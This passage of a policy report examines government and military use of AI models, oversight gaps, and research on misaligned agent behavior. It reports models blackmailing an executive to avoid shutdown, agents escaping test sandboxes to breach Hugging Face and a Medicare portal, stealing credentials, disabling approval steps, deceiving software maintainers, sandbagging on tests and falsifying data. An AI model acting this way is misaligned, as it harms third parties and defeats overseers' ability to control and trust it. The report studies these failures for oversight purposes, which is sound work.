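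Anthropic's punishment can't fully explain why other companies signed. OpenAI and xAI had agreed to classified work by the end of February, before the formal designation, and Hegseth claimed on February 24 that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some developers may simply not have wanted limits beyond the law. The companies that signed in May knew what had happened to Anthropic, but it's hard to tell how many of them would otherwise have asked for further limits.

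OpenAI's contract is the main evidence that safeguards can survive, because the Pentagon signed it and the company still states red lines. But the published clauses mostly restate existing rules, so they are weak evidence that the Pentagon would tolerate a limit it disliked.

OpenAI may also be vulnerable, despite its good relations with the Pentagon. If it controls its classifiers on classified systems, as it says, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would let a future secretary treat that control as a supply-chain risk, so OpenAI's position would depend on staying in favor with the Pentagon.

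The D.C. Circuit's ruling also gives developers a reason to prefer weak safeguards. A usage policy that the developer can't enforce is unlikely to make a weapon fail, but trained refusals might, and the training persuaded the majority. A developer that wants to keep its military contracts could leave its principles in the published terms and train the military version to refuse less. The same pressure would apply to "law-following AI", the proposal to train models to refuse illegal orders. Such a model would sometimes refuse lawful orders by mistake, and a secretary could cite those mistakes as grounds to exclude the developer.

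## What outsiders can learn about government use

Much of what the public knows about Claude Gov came out because Anthropic sued. Anthropic and the government had to explain to a judge who tests the model, what its monitor records and who can switch it off, and neither had published much of that before. No similar lawsuit has revealed details of OpenAI's, Google's or SpaceX's classified work, so outsiders know less about it.

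### The public record in each setting

When developers release a commercial model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. Outside organizations such as Apollo Research test some models before release, and afterwards anyone with an account can try to make them misbehave. The developer decides what goes in the system card, but a researcher who doubts a claim can buy access to the model and check the claim.

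A few new laws add to what developers choose to disclose about their internal use of AI. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries aren't public. Outsiders can also learn a little from system cards, because staff often use the same model that customers later get.

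The record of government use consists mostly of press releases, interviews with officials, redacted contracts and court filings. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these sources about who bought what, but little about how the models behave.

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, it gave no results to support its claim about safety testing. The announcement didn't mention a system card or the company's safety policy, which sets the tests and safeguards that more dangerous models need. So it's unclear whether Anthropic ran all its tests on Claude Gov or relied partly on tests of a commercial model. Results for a commercial model may not carry over, because Anthropic changed how often Claude Gov refuses requests.

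Pistillo and Stix expect that developers will never release such custom models to the public. The models would then miss both the outside testing that some commercial models get before release and researchers' scrutiny afterwards. This matters less for ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil if it is close to the commercial ChatGPT, because outsiders can then learn something about it from tests of the commercial version.

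### What replaced the 2024 framework

President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security came with a public framework that listed forbidden uses. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, the framework required testing, risk assessments, human oversight and an annual inventory. Even without seeing the inventories, outsiders could read the list of forbidden uses and hold an agency to it if one came to light.

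President Trump withdrew all this on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. The new memorandum's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" adds little to existing law. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each term, but leaves the tests to later guidance.

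Critics and supporters read the change differently. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as "lip service". Klare sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and in the executive order on AI that Trump signed three days earlier (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). EPIC has the better case on national-security use, because a list of forbidden uses is much easier to enforce than a general duty to obey the law. Klare's description fits the executive order better, but the government's early access to companies' models doesn't let the public see more of the government's own models.

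Most of the reporting that the June memorandum requires stays inside the executive branch. Agencies must drop contractors that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year and must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers. The waiver clause doesn't require notice to Congress. Under a standard closing provision, nobody can sue the government for breaching the memorandum. The text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its orders. The definition may be left over from a draft, or the classified annex that Trump also ordered may use the term.

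One clause could reduce what developers can do by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Read strictly, the clause is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to run its own blocking classifiers on classified systems, unless the government's approval of those classifiers is enough to satisfy it.

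### Civilian rules and the national-security exemption

The memorandum gave officials until September 3 to write a policy for AI in national-security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements". The policy should be consistent with the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The deadline alone doesn't show that officials met it. The classified annex was due the same day, and outsiders who read the policy might still not know what exceptions the annex makes.

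The White House budget office sets the civilian rules. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires safeguards such as testing and human oversight for high-impact AI, and its companion, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI. Neither applies to AI that is part of a national security system. M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

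Federal law counts a system as a national security system if it is classified or serves intelligence work or the command of forces. Routine applications such as payroll and logistics don't count merely because the military uses them. The assistants that fill in travel forms on GenAI.mil are therefore probably ordinary government AI, so the budget office's safeguards should apply to them. But the Pentagon doesn't have to list its uses, so the public can't easily tell which ones it treats as high-impact. Secrecy doesn't explain this gap, since the Pentagon could publish a list of its unclassified uses now.

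At the Department of Homeland Security, a published prohibition on a use of AI may not rule that use out. The department's revised AI directive covers its intelligence offices and national-security systems as well as its ordinary work. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer has to document the reasons.

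The Department of Homeland Security's updated AI policy bans improper large-scale monitoring of individuals but allows the ban to be waived. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. He pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date and doesn't require notice to Congress or the public. Outsiders who read the policy therefore can't tell whether the ban is currently in force. An agency may well need exceptions in an emergency, but that would justify only a 30-day waiver followed by a report.

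### Weapons and software

The Pentagon's best-known public rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version and applies to the whole department. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, and every system must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

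NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific testing protocols for it. This slightly overstates the gap, because the 2023 text applies the Pentagon's AI ethics principles to AI inside weapons. But a model that proposes a target for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, so it can help select hundreds of targets without the senior review.

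*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but it's hard to know which other software should then count. A tool that summarizes intercepted messages also influences who gets bombed, and the senior officials couldn't review every such tool. A workable rule might cover software that ranks or names targets and leave the rest to ordinary testing.

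Trump's June memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version seems to have drawn public attention since the September deadline, but one could have been issued quietly, as Homeland Security's revised directive was.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, the January 2026 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" clauses, suggests what the update may look like. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He told officials to remove obstacles in processes including testing and certification, and set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. His section on "responsible AI" is mostly about avoiding ideological bias and suppliers' usage limits. A commander could defend this approach by arguing that delay in war also kills people, but it makes the Pentagon's internal testing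 rules a less reliable safeguard than their text suggests.

The department has been stricter about software. An instruction in force since September 8 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires human approval for changes to security- or safety-critical functions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also record which models and versions they used, and that designated authorities must be able to audit the AI services. If a model were found to insert a subtle flaw, officials could in principle use these records to trace the affected programs. The public wouldn't see them. Writing code is also one of the main ways AI companies use AI internally, but no US rule requires them to keep the same records.

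### What Congress has required and proposed

Since the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act, the Pentagon has had to report to Congress on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records an amendment to that requirement, "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". The 2026 act also ordered the department to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. These provisions mainly inform a few committees, which may or may not share what they learn.

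The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 goes much further. It would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. Systems would have to keep records of their target-selection data and logic, and let an operator intervene or shut them down. A repository would record failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from choosing nuclear targets. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

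The repository would be the most useful part of the draft for learning how often models fail, but it would help outsiders only if Congress or independent researchers could see the entries, perhaps with operational details removed. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work against adversaries who adapt. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

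None of this had become law by mid-November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House had passed its own version 216–212, but the Senate had not taken up the committee's draft. Staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027.

### Europe and international research

European law has the same kind of gap. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a company runs them. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so if a company sells one system to both banks and an army, the Act still applies to the banks' use. A system built only for a defense ministry is exempt, even if it is unclassified.

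Researchers often leave military use out too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 World Internet Conference survey led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, calls military applications "an important part" of AI safety governance but does not cover them. It rates the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, and a country could score well even if its army did no testing. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, even in civilian settings, where information is easiest to get.

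The exclusion is understandable, since the survey relies on public information and little would have been available. But policymakers who use such surveys get no warning about a setting that may carry some of the highest stakes.

### Oversight in secret

Government use of AI can be closely scrutinized even when the public sees little of it, because government users answer to several bodies that have no real equivalent at a private developer. The Pentagon's inspector general can audit programs and read classified records. Congressional committees hold closed briefings and control budgets. Military lawyers review new weapons, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that meets in secret, approves some surveillance and reviews the rules for large collection programs. An AI company's safety team may be just as conscientious, but it works for the company it is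 supposed to check.

A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign-intelligence database more than 278,000 times. Overseers could count the searches because the system logged each one. Counting misuse would be harder with a model. If an analyst gave it 10,000 lawfully collected messages and asked which Americans in them opposed a policy, the log might show one prompt instead of hundreds of searches, and an auditor would have to read the prompt to notice anything wrong. The court also doesn't generally review data that agencies buy from brokers, and it has no role in choosing military targets.

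Inspectors general have wider reach but limited independence. The defense secretary can block an inquiry that touches on intelligence or operational plans, although he has to notify Congress. In January 2025 Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. The Pentagon inspector general's 2022 evaluation of Maven covered how the department managed the contracts, not how often the software was wrong.

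Internal legal procedure can also fail when leaders are in a hurry. In the Anthropic case, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had skipped the risk assessment its own rules required. That purchasing decision ended up in court, but a bad legal review of a classified targeting tool probably never would.

Congress has the most power, but its members complain that they don't get enough information to use it. Senator Warren, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, complained of "virtually no details" on the classified AI agreements. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. These complaints are a bad sign, though a committee may have received the details in a closed session.

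The November elections may change this. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and Representative Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee. His list of topics includes contracts with private companies. Oversight that depends this much on which party holds the majority is weaker than oversight by a permanent inspector, but it's more scrutiny than any committee routinely gives a developer's internal models.

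The public has very little evidence of how well any of these bodies handles AI. Secret oversight may be working well, with faults fixed before anyone outside hears of them, or it may barely exist for language models. The public record would look much the same in both cases, so the existence of overseers does not show that anyone has examined a particular model.

### Apollo's proposals for testing standards

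Overseers would have more to examine if agencies tested for misalignment and recorded the results. In October 2025 Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research proposed a way to do this. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and two federal standards bodies to refine their guidance on AI assurance, meaning the evidence that a system will behave as intended. The Pentagon already had two suitable principles, that AI should be "reliable" and "governable", but officials had little guidance on how to test a model for either.

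One proposal is to test models for scheming, in which a model pursues unintended aims while hiding its goals or abilities. Agencies would check models for eight behaviors, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance in tests, copying their own weights elsewhere and secretly reporting information to outsiders. Agencies would also run control evaluations, in which human testers play a disloyal model and try to get around the safeguards. If the scheming tests miss something, the safeguards should still limit the damage.

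Testing would start in a controlled environment. A model that did well would move to realistic but low-stakes work on unclassified material, such as automating documents, and only later to anything sensitive. If a monitor flagged a suspicious answer, testers would replay that exact situation thousands of times in the controlled environment to find out what the model might have done next.

Agencies would have to decide beforehand how many failures they would accept. The number should depend on the job and on what provoked the failure, since a model that lies after a tester gives it a bad goal is less alarming than one that lies unprompted. Pistillo and Stix concede that nobody can yet name a precise threshold.

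A clean test result can still be weak evidence. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is, with about 95% confidence, below roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100 failures a day on a system that handles 100,000 similar requests daily. This estimate assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

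The Pentagon's 2025 deals with AI companies were prototype agreements, which can lead to larger production contracts once the prototype meets agreed "success metrics". Pistillo and Stix suggested adding the scheming tests to those metrics, so that a model that failed would not win the production contract. This needs no new law, but the officials who judge the metrics also want the product, which is a reason to have someone else check the results.

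It's hard to find signs that agencies adopted any of this. The June 2026 memorandum uses similar vocabulary and ordered standardized testing methods by early October, to be published "where appropriate", but it doesn't mention scheming or misalignment. It also rescinded the 2024 framework, one of the documents Pistillo and Stix had cited in support of continuous testing. The tests described in Anthropic's lawsuit compared answers with baselines, which is a different kind of test. The insider-risk memorandum that Pistillo, Stix and colleagues published in June still urged agencies to run adversarial tests, so they presumably didn't think the problem was solved.

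## Experiments on misaligned and escalatory behavior

Outside researchers have run many experiments of the kind Apollo proposed, but on commercial models. The insider-risk argument relies heavily on experiments in which a model works as an agent inside a fictional organization. Others, in which a model leads a country through a simulated crisis, are relevant to military planning.

### Models with an employee's access

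In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each model handled email for a fictional company and had a harmless business goal. The researchers then gave the model a reason to act against the company: executives planned to replace it, or a change in company strategy conflicted with the model's goal.

In the best-known scenario, the model read emails revealing that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. In another scenario, the model could leak confidential military blueprints to an outsider who claimed to share its goal. Models from every developer tested behaved harmfully in at least some runs. Instructing the models not to do so reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it.

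The 96% figure comes from one carefully arranged scenario. The researchers closed off the harmless options, so the model had to either accept failure or do harm. They conceded that putting the affair and the shutdown together in a few emails may have made blackmail look like the expected next step. They knew of no such case in real use.

Blackmail over an affair is unlikely on a classified network, but a model's instructions could well conflict with a change of policy. For example, a command might set up an agent to keep an ally's army supplied, and a new administration might then halt the shipments. The agent would have a goal that conflicts with its new orders, and it would have access to the shipping records.

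Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study in September 2025 on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against such behavior before acting. After this training, the rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some of the drop occurred because the models recognized that they were being tested and behaved better.

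Most scenarios in both studies test whether a model will betray the organization it works for. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out two scenarios in the Apollo and OpenAI study that instead test whether a model will secretly report evidence of crime to Chinese or US authorities. The preprint criticizes the study for never specifying what the model should do. The preprint's own experiments set a company's interests against the law, and it reports that agents covered up fraud and violent crime.

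Covering up crimes is at least as serious a problem for government. A model that deleted the records of an unlawful strike would be loyal to its commander, but an inspector general might never learn of the strike. A test for government use would therefore need to specify which channels a model may use to report wrongdoing. An employee can lawfully take classified evidence to an inspector general but not email it to a newspaper.

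### Astra's unrequested attacks

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested whether the model would launch a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. In such an attack, someone plants malicious code in software that the real target and many other people will download.

AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every command, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. The first results, published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), show that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

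On September 28 AISI published a comparison with older models, in which Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The 12% and 29.2% figures probably come from different sets of runs, so they don't show that Astra got worse during September.

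These attacks involved a lot of planning. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, made useful contributions to win their trust, and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, its reasoning mentioned the scope of the assignment every time, so it wasn't simply unaware of the limits.

Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgment, Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. This matters for agencies that rely on human approval, because an agent that asks a duty officer for permission and gets an out-of-office message should stop rather than treat the message as approval.

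Clear instructions cut the rate of attacks from 12% to 0.4%, a large improvement for little effort. Military planners are used to writing down what a unit may and may not do, but a clerk who builds an agent on GenAI.mil in ten minutes will leave most of those limits out. AISI also still saw occasional attacks after it told Astra that only listed local systems were in scope.

AISI ran the tests with Astra's cyber classifiers off. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this kind of attack, so the 29.2% figure overstates the danger from the commercial product. The test conditions are closer to those of Claude Gov, whose monitor can't block anything. OpenAI says it runs classifiers on its classified service, so the AISI result may not apply there.

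### Milder results for the same model

Astra did much better in other tests. OpenAI claimed that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and that Astra never did, as quoted by Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. This ranking is the opposite of AISI's.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each earlier conversation, let Astra or Sol take the final turn, and had another model simulate the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (about 1 in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's for behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

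The flagged cases resemble what could go wrong in an office. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, Astra set up a helper that ran every hour, gave the helper every available permission, and turned off the approval step for each action. On a military network, a credential taken this way could open files the user has no right to see.

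Replayed tasks are much better evidence than invented scenarios of how often ordinary work goes wrong. The replays were also fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But the count of problems includes only what the monitor caught, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol.

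Apollo had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do. Apollo put little weight on these low rates because Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think.

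Astra seems to behave better than Sol in routine work but worse in at least one kind of high-pressure cyber exercise. OpenAI's replays are probably more relevant to an agency buying a model to summarize documents, while AISI's test is more relevant to Army Cyber Command, which is building agents that may attack networks.

The damage a disobedient model could do depends on its skill. On December 1 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, while Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models were following instructions, so the test doesn't measure misconduct. Nobody was defending the network, but the result suggests that a model that went beyond its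 assignment on a real network might take over much of it.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Critics can fairly object that researchers build these situations to produce bad behavior. In many early demonstrations, researchers even gave the model a bad goal in its instructions. There is also evidence of scheming by models that were given no such goal, but Pistillo and Stix describe it as preliminary.

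The experiment is contrived, but it can still show how agents might fail, just as a crash test shows engineers where a car will crumple. It doesn't measure how often agents fail in actual use, so the 96% blackmail rate is no guide to how many agents on GenAI.mil would misbehave.

AISI can better defend the Astra test, because it modeled the scenario on attacks that AI agents had carried out against real open-source projects. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents in one of its cyber evaluations taking sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In October AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

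A harder problem is that models often suspect they are in a simulation. Astra often raised this possibility and sometimes spotted real mistakes in AISI's simulated internet. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that such an attack was "possible" outside a simulation.

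Suspecting a test can also make a model misbehave less. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. A result is therefore less reliable when models often suspect a test, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

Models can also mistake real situations for simulations. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same confusion could easily arise in the military, which constantly runs exercises, some on the same networks and software as real operations. An agent that broke rules only during exercises would still be dangerous if it mistook a real alert for a drill.

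### How the crisis games work

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is the best-known early study. The researchers put copies of a model in charge of eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks and scored each action by severity, with nuclear strikes scored far above everything else. All five models they tested escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. The most violent was a base version of GPT-4 without safety training. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly a starting point.

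In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both sides wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. They moved simultaneously. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorized launch. Only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

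Payne scored moves on a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 ladder. Complete surrender scored -95, returning to the starting position 0, major conventional operations 80, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Payne showed the models descriptions of the options but not their scores. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached Payne's four nuclear thresholds.

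| Threshold | Score | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling | 125 or more | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes | 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In the last row, GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games. In both, it chose a lower rung before the accident rule raised the result to 1,000. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Gemini's 7% represents a single game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war.

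The ladder also ranks some threats above actual nuclear use. A "Strategic Nuclear Threat" scores 850, while an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", in which weapons go off, scores 725. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. If he counted by score, as the thresholds suggest, that figure could include games in which a side only threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The models' tendency not to back down doesn't depend on that scoring problem. The ladder had eight conciliatory options, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

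GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest scores was 175, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, the median was 900, and it won six of eight. If its six wins had been distributed at random among those twelve games, the chance of all six falling in deadline games would be only about 3%. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but the deadline games also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

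### What the games can and can't show

Payne's instructions encouraged some of the escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the rising power that "this opportunity may not come again", and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. A model that played that leader recklessly was partly following instructions. Every model also knew, or could easily have guessed, that nobody would die.

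Payne replies that the scenarios are deliberately artificial and that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He sees the games as an inexpensive way to study strategy, provided researchers first establish where models do and don't reason like people. This defense is reasonable, but it also means the games shouldn't be used to estimate the chance of nuclear war.

Payne's tournament had no human players. He calls the rate of nuclear use very high by historical standards, but real leaders risked losing cities, so a fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne says they found the models significantly more aggressive, though they also reported considerable agreement between models and experts. They tested older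 models than Payne did, so it remains unclear whether GPT-5.2 is more reckless than a human player would be.

According to the public evidence, the models in Maven filter information and suggest options but do not command forces. The games are still relevant to that work. If a staff officer asks for five responses to a missile test, and the model proposes concessions as rarely as Payne's players made them, the commander may see five versions of standing firm and choose one without ever overruling the model.

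### From commercial models to government versions

None of these experiments used Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil or Grok for Government, and none ran on a classified network. Like developers' own safety tests, they are weaker evidence about Claude Gov than about government versions close to the commercial product.

A model that refuses less could be safer in some ways. If training leads a model to object to its work, that objection can cause both refusals and leaks. In Anthropic's study, conflict between the model's goal and the organization's plans was enough to make some models act against the organization. A model that accepts intelligence gathering as legitimate has less reason to sabotage it or report it to outsiders. Its users also have less reason to look for ways around its refusals that might weaken other safeguards.

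Training a model to refuse less could also remove restraint that the Pentagon would like to keep. Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training explains why GPT-5.2 held back when it had no deadline and tried to limit its strikes to military targets even when it had one, but he can't prove this from outside the company. The base GPT-4 was violent in Rivera's games, which is consistent with his suspicion, though a base model lacks much other training besides training to refuse. A more compliant model would also be more likely to carry out an unlawful order.

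Narrow training can have broad side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class. That is mildly reassuring about training models for military use, since the training can present its tasks as legitimate work, but it also suggests that small details of the training data can greatly affect how a model behaves.

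Researchers could settle much of this by running the same tests on a commercial model and its government version. Five hundred runs of each would be enough to detect an attack rate doubling from 6% to 12%, but far too few to detect a doubling of a rate as low as the one in OpenAI's replays. Measuring rare failures takes tens of thousands of realistic tasks, which OpenAI could draw from records of its own staff's work. The government would hold the equivalent records for work on an air-gapped network, so the Pentagon would have to run the replays itself or let cleared outsiders do it.

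## Failures that have been reported, and how they came to light

The record of real failures is incomplete because the public learns of a failure only if someone notices and discloses it. The best-documented cases of 2026 come from developers' testing and training. In one, the victim was a government agency that wasn't using the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with their usual cyber safeguards off. The agents were supposed to stay in an environment cut off from the open internet, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages and reached the internet on July 8. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their exercises.

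One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Another uploaded a dataset built so that Hugging Face's server, when it processed the dataset, returned some of the server's own files, including credentials for the company's internal systems. The agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters less than 13 hours after running code on a single machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

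Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16, three days after the intrusion ended. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about agents misbehaving inside OpenAI's network led to an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on July 21.

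OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on the package server, and by May 26 some had used the server to get onto the internet. An internal team saw some of this at about the same time. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning the network, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity knocked out the server on July 4, and responders then found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and the agents got out again the next day.

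Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The outside check on its account is limited because OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June 27 decision.

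The July 4 outage is a useful comparison for a classified network because the damage stayed inside OpenAI. The company described the outage while explaining a breach that had harmed someone else. If the agents had never left OpenAI's systems, outsiders might not have heard about the outage.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. When it failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It found a way to make the server follow instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. It then read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file.

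The Medicare portal was an old system that held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agents' visits to three other government sites appeared normal. One of those sites belonged to New South Wales's crime statistics bureau, and the state's premier has said an OpenAI agent accessed a research database there. It isn't clear whether he and Marles meant the same visit.

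OpenAI found the breach, which the Australian government hadn't noticed, on August 11, after 54 days, during a review of past runs that it had started because of Hugging Face. It took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia, a gap it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the total delay at 84 days, though it is 83 if both dates are counted in Australian time.

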